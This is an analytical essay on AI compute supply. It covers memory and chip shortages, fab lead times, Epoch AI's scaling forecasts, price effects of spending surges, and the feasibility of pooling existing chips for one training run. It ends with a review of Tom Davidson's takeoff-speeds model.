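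Memory is now very scarce. SK hynix (2026), one of the main HBM suppliers, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because advanced memory is difficult to make and new plants take a long time to build. Counting both signed contracts and sales still under negotiation, the company has effectively sold all the DRAM and HBM it can make through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Long-term agreements with 14 large customers already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

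SK hynix also told investors that customers want more than twice as much memory as it can supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). This probably overstates the shortage, because customers can ask several suppliers for the same memory and a supplier gains from making buyers anxious. But the long-term agreements require deposits, which customers would be unlikely to pay for memory they didn't want.

The company's forecasts suggest that spending could outrun supply in 2027, with cloud companies increasing their capex by more than 60 percent while the amount of DRAM the industry can sell grows by around 25 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because capex also pays for buildings and processors, and memory makers can give AI a larger share of their output. Some customers are also choosing stacks with eight layers of memory instead of 12, so that they can build more AI chips from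 the same supply.

Packaging was the tighter limit a few years ago, but TSMC expanded it quickly. At the end of 2023 it could package 14,000–15,000 wafers a month (a wafer is a silicon disc that holds many chips). It expected to reach 33,000–35,000 a month by the end of 2024 and planned to then increase capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026, which would take it to almost 90,000. Packaging plants still need specialised equipment and trained staff, but they are easier to add than plants that make processors or memory.

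Processor supply responds slowly to investment. TSMC planned capex of $52–56 billion for 2026, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January that this would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, because a new plant takes two to three years to build. American plants took about two and a half years on average between 2010 and 2020, not counting permits. In the meantime, chipmakers can't take over other industries' factories the way weapons makers did in 1942.

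Upgrading an existing plant is faster, but it requires machines that few companies can make. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML's equipment takes 12 to 18 months to deliver, according to Epoch AI. The chipmaker then has to install each machine and adjust the process until most of the chips work, which brings the total to about two years. ASML sells only a few dozen of these machines a year and depends on suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. If chipmakers wanted many more machines than ASML had planned for, those suppliers would have to expand first.

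### An extra year for each tenfold increase

Epoch AI derives a rule from its lead-time estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year. The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, which is four tenfold steps. The rule is rough, since the estimated increase over the last two steps, from $3 billion to $300 billion, is about a year and a half per step. Epoch AI also says the true increase might be only four months instead of eight, but the eight-month figure doesn't match its own figure of a year.

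Epoch AI applied the rule to OpenAI, which it estimated had $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the value of its computing would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. The forecast is for a "trillion-dollar cluster", but the calculation covers all of the developer's computing, not one machine.

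Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so the rule of an extra year for each step should add less than two years. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay by letting the extra time accumulate, as it would if investors waited to see what each expansion earned before paying for the next.

| Assumption | OpenAI's computing reaches $1 trillion | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lead times stay the same | Around 2030 | 2.2-fold |
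| Each step takes a year longer, but the developer keeps ordering on schedule | Around 2032 | 1.8-fold |
| The delays accumulate, as Epoch AI expects | Around 2035 | 1.5-fold |

Developers have mostly kept ordering on schedule so far. Builders began work on Hyperion in late 2024, when the largest AI data centre had the capacity of only 100,000 H100s, without waiting to see whether a site of a million would work. Developers can still limit their risk by opening a campus one building at a time and cancelling later buildings.

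Growth had not slowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI found in June that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Most of its simulations, which allowed for errors in each site's size and opening date, gave growth of between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues had found a doubling time of nine months for 2019 to 2025. The world's total stock of AI computing also grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026).

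These growth rates are for computing power, whereas Epoch AI's forecast was in dollars. If a dollar buys 1.39 times as much computing each year, 3.3-fold growth at the largest site requires spending growth of about 2.4-fold. That is slightly faster than the 2.2-fold trend that Epoch AI expected longer lead times to break.

Growth looks slower over the next two years. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, it projects that growth will return to the trend as sites in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and at Hyperion open, but Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents would still be about 30 percent below the roughly five million the trend implies for the start of 2028. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, capacity would grow about 2.2-fold a year, or 1.6-fold in dollars, though measuring from a new record exaggerates the slowdown.

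Power capacity gives a similar picture. The record for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would rise from New Carlisle's 1.037 gigawatts to about 3.6 gigawatts by spring 2028. The largest site Epoch AI is tracking, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 gigawatts by then. A developer could still overtake Fairwater with a site where construction hasn't started, but would have to finish it in about 18 months.

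The evidence fits a delay of one or two years better than a delay of five years. But it is a weak test of Epoch AI's forecast, because companies planned most of the record-setting sites before the forecast was made, and a single site can grow faster than a developer's total computing power. A stronger test will come when developers need more chips than existing plants can make.

### What extra money buys when supply is short

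If buyers spend more on chips than chipmakers can supply at the old price, the price rises. The average price changes by

new price ÷ old price = growth in spending ÷ growth in supply

If spending doubles while supply rises 20 percent, the average price rises to 1.67 times its earlier level (2 ÷ 1.2). Suppose buyers spent $100 billion last year and spend $200 billion this year. They get chips that would have cost $120 billion last year, so $80 billion of the extra $100 billion goes to higher prices rather than more computing power.

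| Growth in spending | Growth in supply | Average price | Share of extra money that buys extra chips, at old prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 20% | 1.67 times | 20% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 1.33 times | 50% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 8.3 times | 2% |
| 10-fold | 100% | 5 times | 11% |

The adjustment costs in *GATE* are one way to allow for this effect.

The average price also understates what buyers without contracts pay. Suppose that in the first example, contracts at the old price cover $50 billion worth of chips. The other buyers then have $150 billion to spend on chips that would have cost $70 billion a year earlier, so they pay 2.1 times the old price. SK hynix's contracts let prices move within an agreed range, so they protect its customers only partly. A company or government that starts buying late with a lot of money would still raise prices mostly for itself and others without contracts.

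SK hynix's accounts show the effect on a large scale. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that the company's DRAM prices rose by a percentage in the high 20s in the third quarter, and its prices for NAND, the memory used for storage, rose by around 25 percent, while its revenue rose 32 percent. If prices rose 27 percent overall, the company sold only about 4 percent more memory, before allowing for exchange rates and changes in what customers bought.

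The company's revenue more than quadrupled from a year earlier, and its operating profit rose more than sevenfold. About 90 percent of the extra revenue became operating profit instead of covering the cost of making more memory. Operating profit was 80 percent of revenue, and the company plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026.

The largest gains go to whoever controls the scarcest input. In 2024, a shortage of packaging limited the supply of AI chips. Memory is scarcest now, so its makers can charge the most. If memory became plentiful while power remained short, owners of sites with a working grid connection could raise their rents. Developers that already have chips or long contracts also gain, because their rivals have to pay more to catch up. Phone and computer makers lose, because they compete for the same memory without profits from AI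 to pay for it.

High prices bring in more supply, but slowly. SK hynix plans to spend much more on equipment and plants in 2027 than in 2026. It expects one new plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and will then start up the first of several plants at Yongin. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company will put up factory buildings early, open their clean rooms in stages and install machines as demand appears. Once a building is in place, increasing output requires only adding machines, which could take years off the lead time.

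This strategy also protects SK hynix from building too much, as memory makers have often done after a boom, because the company can leave the clean rooms empty if orders weaken. The company warns that more factories won't bring a proportional increase in supply, because advanced memory takes more steps to make and each new generation of the process gives a smaller gain.

### What power and chips could allow by 2030

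In a 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that these supplies would probably support a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 if developers were willing to pay. Power was likely to be the first limit, followed by chips. Epoch AI later estimated the same size of run for a national project.

| Limit | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
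| Power at sites across the United States | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a 27-megawatt system. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

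To see whether a developer could get that much, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030. It assumed the largest company would have a third of this and could use 80 percent of its share for one training run, which gives 8 gigawatts. For chips, it assumed production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year and one developer would own 10 to 40 percent of the total. The middle estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

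The power projection now looks too low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that AI's power capacity worldwide had reached New York State's peak demand, also about 30 gigawatts. The United States has most of that capacity, so it already had much of what was projected for 2030. New Carlisle has also passed the low end of the range for a single campus.

Chips could also arrive sooner than Epoch AI expected. If a developer could train on a fifth of the world's stock, it would have 100 million H100-equivalents once that stock reached 500 million. The stock would reach that size in late 2028 if it grew 3.3-fold a year from the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. But memory makers would have to support that growth in AI computing while their total DRAM output grows by about a quarter.

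The estimate that a single site could support a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 still seems reasonable. Such a run needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, more than five times Hyperion's projected capacity at the start of 2028. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from then, the largest site would reach that size in mid-2029. If it grew 2.2-fold a year, the largest site would reach it in early 2030.

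A surge in spending could raise the limit by taking advanced chip production away from other products. Epoch AI calculated that using all of TSMC's most advanced plants for AI chips from 2024 to 2030 would have made about ten times as much computing possible. Packaging and memory production would have had to grow to match, and phone and computer makers would have lost most of their supply. New plants would help much less by 2030 because their lead time is four to five years. A plant that investors agreed to finance at the start of 2027 would not produce chips in quantity until at least 2031.

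## Whether existing computing power could be pooled for one training run

Pooling chips already running in data centres is the only way to do a much larger training run without new chips, and it spares a developer the wait for factories, builders and power companies. The possible gain depends on what share of the world's chips the largest run uses today, and on whether chips with different owners in different places can train one model.

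### Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. This assumes a chip starts running three months after its sale. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running.

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, down from the 3.3-fold yearly growth it had measured from 2022. At the newer rate, companies had bought about 41 million H100-equivalents by the end of September and should be running about that many in early December. Epoch AI also found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Applying that rate to the 2025 additions gives almost the same total.

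The five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter of the stock, largely because it designs its own chips, called TPUs.

The companies that train the best models own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Google and Meta give only part of their chips to their AI laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, shown here with each developer's share of 16 million running chips:

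| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of the world's running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

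Together the five used about 38 percent of the world's chips. The rest are used to select advertisements and posts for social networks, run freely available models, make images and video, or serve smaller developers.

### How much of it goes into the largest run

Developers use only a small part of their computing power for the training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6 percent of this went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Because experiments leave chips idle more often, final runs probably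 account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending.

Serving customers took roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took a tenth of the other half, they used about 5 percent of the company's computing power over the year. If one three-month run had used the entire 5 percent, it would have occupied 20 percent of the company's chips while it lasted.

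The largest known training run, Grok 4, gives a figure between those two. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 145,000 H100s could perform in 100 days at 40 percent of full speed. That number of chips is 8 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and 0.9 percent of the world's running chips.

### What pooling would add

The size of a run is

FLOP = world's chips × run share × speed of one chip × length of the run × efficiency

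If only the run share changes, then

gain = new run share ÷ old run share

The table applies this to the chips running at the end of 2025, with the 145,000 chips for Grok 4 as the starting point.

| Chips pooled for one run | H100-equivalents | Run share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything OpenAI used | 1.74 million | 11% | 12-fold |
| Everything Google owned | 4 million | 25% | 28-fold |
| Everything the five developers used | 6.1 million | 38% | 42-fold |
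| Every chip in the United States | 12 million | 75% | 83-fold |
| Every chip in the world | 16 million | 100% | 110-fold |

The American share is uncertain. *Compute Power by Geography*, a website that reworks Epoch AI's data, gives 77.6 percent, but only for the 482 computing clusters whose location and performance are known. If the share were 70 percent, the gain would be 77-fold.

All five gains are upper limits. If training Grok 4 used all 200,000 chips in Colossus, the gains are more than a quarter smaller. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, when the world had far fewer chips, and another developer may have trained something larger by December without publishing its size. Even using the table's figures, a hundredfold increase would have required about 90 percent of the AI chips running worldwide.

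Epoch AI estimates that consolidation would multiply the leading American project's computing four to five times. This is much lower than 83 because Epoch assumes that the project would keep using the same fraction of its chips for its largest run, and the rest for experiments and customers. A company with 20 to 25 percent of the country's chips would have four to five times as many if it received them all. OpenAI, with about 15 percent, would have had seven times as many. Using all of them for a single run would have multiplied that run's computing by another factor of 12.

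### Moving data between distant chips

Chips training one model together must exchange data constantly. Developers usually divide both the model and the training text among them. A group of chips in one building holds a single copy of the model, split among them, and the chips pass intermediate results to each other thousands of times in every training step. Other groups hold identical copies and process different text. At the end of the step, each group has a gradient, a list of how much every parameter should change. The groups average their gradients and apply the same changes, so their copies stay identical.

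Only the exchange of gradients can take place between distant cities during a training run. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through optical fibre. One such delay per training step hardly matters, but 3,000 would add a minute to a step that might otherwise take ten seconds.

The bigger difficulty with gradients is their size. A gradient for a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is fast for an ordinary business, takes 27 minutes. At one terabit a second it takes 16 seconds, still longer than the step.

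Researchers get around this by exchanging data less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change. Suppose that sites exchange changes every 100 steps and compress them to a quarter of their size. Each exchange then takes about seven minutes over the slow connection. At ten seconds per step, 100 steps take almost 17 minutes, so the transfer can finish while the chips work on the next 100. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges. Averaging them recovers most of what each has learned, but more tends to be lost as the number of sites grows.

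### Why a hundred times more chips is less than a hundred times better

More copies also mean that the model processes more text in each step. The amount per step is called the batch size, and above a certain level, the critical batch size, extra text mostly repeats what the rest of the batch has already shown. McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off in 2018 with two simple formulas:

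steps needed ÷ fewest possible steps = 1 + (critical batch size ÷ batch size)

text needed ÷ least possible text = 1 + (batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of text. If a developer then used ten times as many chips to process batches ten times as large, the number of steps would fall from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum. Training would be only 1.8 times as fast and would use 5.5 times as much computing. Larger runs can use larger batches efficiently, and a larger model can occupy more chips per copy, so the number of chips that a run can use well isn't fixed, but a developer can't simply add a million chips to a run designed for 100,000.

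Mixed hardware wastes some of the pool too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up just over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that most of the rest comes from Google's and Amazon's. Each chip family needs its own software, and if all the copies of the model wait for each other, the run goes at the speed of the slowest. The H100-equivalent does not capture these differences. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the unit compares only each chip's maximum rate of 8-bit operations, so Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s whatever the task.

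A pooled run would also have to cope with frequent breakdowns. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 16 million would be interrupted about every 11 seconds. No developer could restart the whole run each time, so each site would have to be able to fail and rejoin while the others continue.

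Engineers would need to find most of these problems in smaller trials first. Epoch AI says that developers normally do scaling experiments and "derisking runs" before attempting a much larger run, and suggests that this is partly why GPT-4.5, which was roughly ten times larger than its predecessor, took more time and staff than OpenAI expected. A developer that went straight to a run 50 or 100 times larger would risk wasting several months of very expensive computing time on methods that nobody had tried at that size.

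### Results from training across distant sites

Large companies already train models in more than one data centre, using fast private networks. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once. Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 and reported that the chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with dedicated fibre so they can work on one model. None of the three has published the size of the model or how far apart the sites were during a run, so outsiders can't tell how much harder training would be across 20 sites instead of two or three.

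Experiments over slower connections are better documented but far smaller. Prime Intellect, a start-up, finished training its INTELLECT-1 model in November 2024 on up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s, across three continents. The largest such project is Covenant AI's Covenant-72B, described in March 2026, which had about 20 participants at a time connected over the ordinary internet. Google DeepMind reported the most useful test for a company that wants to pool its own sites. Using a version of DiLoCo in which sites don't wait for each other, it trained a model in four regions of the United States over links of only 2–5 gigabits a second. The model scored almost as well as one trained conventionally. The method also worked with two generations of TPU in a single run.

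| Project | Parameters | Where the chips were | Efficiency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines on three continents | 4% of computing time within the US, 17% worldwide |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Not published | Several data centres on Google's network | Just under 7% of the run's time |
| Google DeepMind's test, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | Slightly lower test scores |
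| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | About 20 participants | About 6% of computing time |

The losses are encouragingly small, but they measure the time chips spent waiting, not how much less a model learns from each step when its copies drift apart. The scale is also far below what pooling would need. Covenant-72B processed 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's. A run on every chip in the world at the end of 2025 would have been a hundred times larger than Grok 4's.

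### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Most of the computing can go into producing attempts. Thousands of copies of the model can do this separately because no copy needs the others' output.

The copies send back only text and some numbers about it. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, 50 million times smaller than the two-terabyte gradient in the earlier example. The computers that update the model still have to send out the new version from time to time, but that is a one-way broadcast, and a site that receives it late can keep working with the old version. A chip too old or too slow for ordinary training can still contribute attempts if its site has enough memory to hold the model.

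Prime Intellect tested this in May 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Volunteers' computers around the world produced the attempts, while a central group of chips did the training. The model still improved when the attempts came from versions of the model that were several steps out of date.

It is unclear how far this approach can scale. The current model learns little from attempts made by a very old version. The central group has to process everything the copies send, so it must grow too, and it needs the same fast connections as any other training system. Developers would also need enough difficult problems with answers that a program can check to keep millions of chips usefully busy.

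### What it costs to take chips from customers

At the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's computing power used for research came to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, six times what Grok 4 needed. OpenAI could have used all of it for one training run without turning away customers, but it would have had to stop every experiment for three months, including those it uses to learn how to train the next model.

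Taking the other half would have doubled the run again, but it would have cost much more. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a three-month shutdown would lose it most of that, along with any customers who switched to a competitor for good. Anthropic has even more to lose. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and took in $17 billion. Since only part of its computing serves customers, each chip serving them brings in far more than it costs to rent. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing for running models is likely soon, especially for agents' long tasks, and that may raise prices further.

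A buyer could try to outbid other customers for their chips. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that Anthropic paid about $2 in 2024. At those prices, renting all 41 million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost between $200 billion and $560 billion. Cotra's ceiling for one run, 1 percent of US GDP, falls within that range. The actual price would be higher, because many owners would hold out for more once they knew that someone wanted every chip.

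There is little spare capacity to rent instead. Epoch AI says large AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their maximum power, because of idle time and maintenance. Keeping every chip constantly busy would therefore add at most two-thirds to their current computing output, and repairs would use up some of that gain.

### Contracts, owners and governments

Even Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone, can't freely use them all. About half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud division, whose customers include Anthropic. Google would have to break contracts with its competitors to build a larger model than theirs. Microsoft also uses chips to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers. These chips may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, but Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to move such chips to research.

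Outside investors and lenders who help pay for data centres also have a say. A lender that expects to be repaid from customers' rent would object if the owner sent those customers away.

A government could override some of these interests, but American law gives it less power to do so than some supporters of a national project think. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, and this priority might extend to cloud computing. The part of the act that authorised requisitions lapsed in 1953, though Epoch AI assumes that the government can still use the act to requisition electricity generation. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. A president who wanted to take over data centres would probably need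 a new law.

Chips abroad are harder to pool. American companies own data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, but host governments could forbid their use for an American project. Leaving out China would shrink an American pool much less. *Compute Power by Geography* puts China's share of located computing power at 10.8 percent, and Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

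The number of sites is also an obstacle. In September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a project that connected all of them would still lack more than half of the total.

### What could be pooled in months and in years

One forum commenter argues that a hundredfold jump in computing power within months would have to come from existing chips, because builders can't finish a large new site that quickly. The commenter expects a leading training system of 2027–2029 to draw about 5 gigawatts. A hundred times that is 500 gigawatts, about the average electricity use of the entire United States. The commenter thinks it more likely that someone finds a way to improve a single AI using loosely connected computing power around the world.

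The commenter also thinks that ordinary training would run out of text first, and a rough calculation supports this. A common rule recommends training a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter. All 16 million chips running at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model with 21 trillion parameters on 430 trillion tokens. One widely used estimate puts the world's usable public text at around 300 trillion tokens. Developers could repeat some of it or add video, but reinforcement learning is a more natural use for so many scattered chips. The commenter cautions that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning is useful, or even works, at anything like that scale. The commenter adds that AI systems as capable as people might quickly find a way, and would then be worth more than whatever the chips were doing before. That may be right, but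 it doesn't explain how a developer would first build such a system.

A single developer could probably put about 5 percent of the world's chips into one run within a few months by suspending its experiments, and perhaps 10 percent if it also stopped serving customers. On the end-2025 figures, that is 6 to 12 times the largest known run. A government with emergency powers might pool slightly more by taking over a few of the largest sites that use the same kind of chip. Neither would get the full benefit of the added chips, because the software and the training method would be new at that size.

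In two or three years, a determined national project could perhaps pool 20 to 40 percent of existing computing power. That timescale allows for new laws, compensation, fibre between the main sites and a series of trial runs. The gain would be 22-fold to 44-fold at constant efficiency, or half that if half of the computing were wasted because the sites' copies of the model drifted apart and the batches were too large. Reinforcement learning could use a larger share because it can run with poor connections and older chips. These percentages are judgments, and their technical basis would change quickly if a company published a successful run on a million chips at ten distant sites.

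Ordinary competition is already pooling some of the world's computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, as Epoch AI supposes in one example, their combined share will double in about two and a half years. Each company would then have more chips to put into a training run, but it would gain proportionally less by taking over everyone else's. A developer with 40 percent of the world's chips could increase its supply only 2.5-fold by acquiring all the rest.

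## What a spending surge, or its end, would do to AI progress

Tom Davidson made the most detailed attempt to connect a jump in computing power to more capable AI in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it, a period he calls takeoff. He weighted each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if companies could profitably adopt it for that task within a year, even if they don't.

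### Davidson's model

Like *GATE*, Davidson's model uses effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. For one training run, it is the product of three factors:

effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × quality of the algorithms

Davidson estimates how much more effective compute the more capable AI would need and how fast developers could add it.

Tom Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, but he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, a factor of almost 100,000. Comparing brain size with intelligence in people suggests a factor of only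 about 100.

Spending in the model depends on when investors and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. This happens once AI could do 6 percent of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year, although a footnote gives the threshold as 3 percent. The table shows the growth rates and limits from the full *Takeoff speeds report*, converted to yearly multiples. The first three figures for the period before the wake-up come from comparing Davidson's forecasts for 2030 with 2022 levels.

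| | Yearly growth before waking | Yearly growth after waking | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on computing | about 1.2-fold | 1.25-fold | 10% of world GDP |
| Share of the world's computing in the largest run | about 1.7-fold until 2030, then constant | 2.1-fold to 3-fold | 10% of a year's computing |
| Cost of the largest run | about 2.1-fold until 2030 | 2.6-fold to 3.7-fold, later 1.25-fold | 1% of world GDP |
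| Spending on chip research | 1.05-fold | 1.19-fold | 1% of world GDP |
| Spending on algorithm research | 1.22-fold | 1.28-fold | – |

The ranges after waking come from Davidson's two growth rates for the run share. Even at the higher rate, waking speeds up spending less than the term suggests, because the cost of the largest run was already doubling each year in his forecast and grows at most 3.7-fold a year afterwards. Once the run share reaches its limit, the cost can grow only as fast as world spending on computing. The limit of 1 percent of world GDP, or about $1 trillion, is four times the 0.25 percent cap that Davidson attributes to Cotra. Most of his simulations reach full automation before any run costs $1 trillion.

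In a simple version of the model, human investment alone takes about eight years to provide the extra factor of 10,000. In a fuller version, bottlenecks lengthen this to about 12 years, but having AI do part of the work of improving chips and algorithms then shortens it to about five. In 10,000 simulations that Davidson ran with different inputs, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth of the simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the equations, gives a median of 3.6 years for its version of the model.

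Davidson puts the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 25 percent. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he says most of these fast cases depend on developers using a larger fraction of the world's chips for training, which they could do without waiting for more to be made. For example, one large company could buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and use it for a training run with 100 times as much compute as any before it. If full automation needed only 100 times more effective compute than partial automation, that purchase could provide the entire increase.

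The largest training run could grow about 40-fold from this source before reaching Davidson's own limit, so a hundredfold increase is no longer possible within it. The limit is 10 percent of the world's computing for a year, equivalent to using 30 percent of the world's chips for four months. Grok 4 used about 0.9 percent of the chips running at the end of 2025 for 100 days, or 0.25 percent of a year's computing. A single developer could probably manage only a 6-fold to 12-fold increase within months.

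### Why more money might not bring faster progress

Davidson gives several reasons why a surge might achieve less than its size suggests. New researchers can take years to reach the cutting edge, especially in chip design. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some duplicate each other's work and some steps can't start until others finish. Chip production is also hard to expand. He estimates growth of 25 percent a year, based on TSMC's past revenue, wartime munitions production and the time it takes to build a chip plant. He would be surprised by growth below 10 percent or above about 50 percent.

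Better chips would arrive even more slowly than additional ones. In the model, computing per dollar depends on the total ever spent on chip research, and each doubling of that total brings about five doublings in computing per dollar. If growth in yearly research spending rose from 5 percent to 17 percent, the total would take about eight years to reach even 10 percent growth, because one year's budget is small compared with everything spent before. So in its first few years, a spending surge would buy more chips, but they would be little better than without the surge.

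Davidson also tested which inputs change the length of takeoff most. The top two are the compute needed for full automation and the gap between partial and full automation, followed by how much progress researchers lose by working in parallel. The growth of spending isn't among the seven he lists, although it matters a great deal when the gap between partial and full automation is small.

### Criticism of the model

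One critic examined the model's code and found an odd result in the timing of the wake-up. The code calculates the compute needed for 5 percent of tasks from the compute needed for all of them:

compute for 5% of tasks = compute for all tasks ÷ gap^1.36

With Davidson's best guesses, all tasks need 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap is 10,000, and 5 percent of tasks need about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the hardest tasks instead need 1,000 times more compute, but the requirement for the first 20 percent stays the same, both numbers on the right of the equation rise 1,000-fold and the compute needed for 5 percent of tasks falls to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Evidence that the hardest tasks are harder to automate therefore lowers the estimated compute for the easiest ones, and in this example investors wake up more than two years earlier.

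The critic's wider objection is that Davidson defends the model's inputs at length but not its structure. In the model, spending keeps rising after the wake-up until it reaches a limit. But investors could lose interest partway through if, for example, AI took over some easy tasks early and a shortage of good training data delayed the rest. This could happen even if full automation didn't need an extreme amount of compute.

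Davidson concedes much of this. He doesn't calculate how much companies would gain from larger training runs, and he calls his assumptions about investment before and after the wake-up "hacky". He also encouraged Trent Kannegieter to publish a review that gives five independent arguments for later dates than the report's. The median of three years is therefore best read as what follows if money, chips and research respond as Davidson assumes, and it provides little independent evidence that they will.

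### What has happened since 2023

Investment has risen much sooner than Davidson expected, but suppliers have had the trouble he predicted.

| Davidson's assumption or forecast | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Investors wake up when AI could do 6% of cognitive tasks | Spending surged while OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about 0.2% of world wages |
| The largest run costs about $4 billion in 2030 | A run using all of Abilene would cost about $3 billion in 2026 |
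| World spending on computing grows 1.25-fold a year after waking | The four hyperscalers' capex grew 1.6-fold to 1.8-fold a year from 2024 to 2026 |
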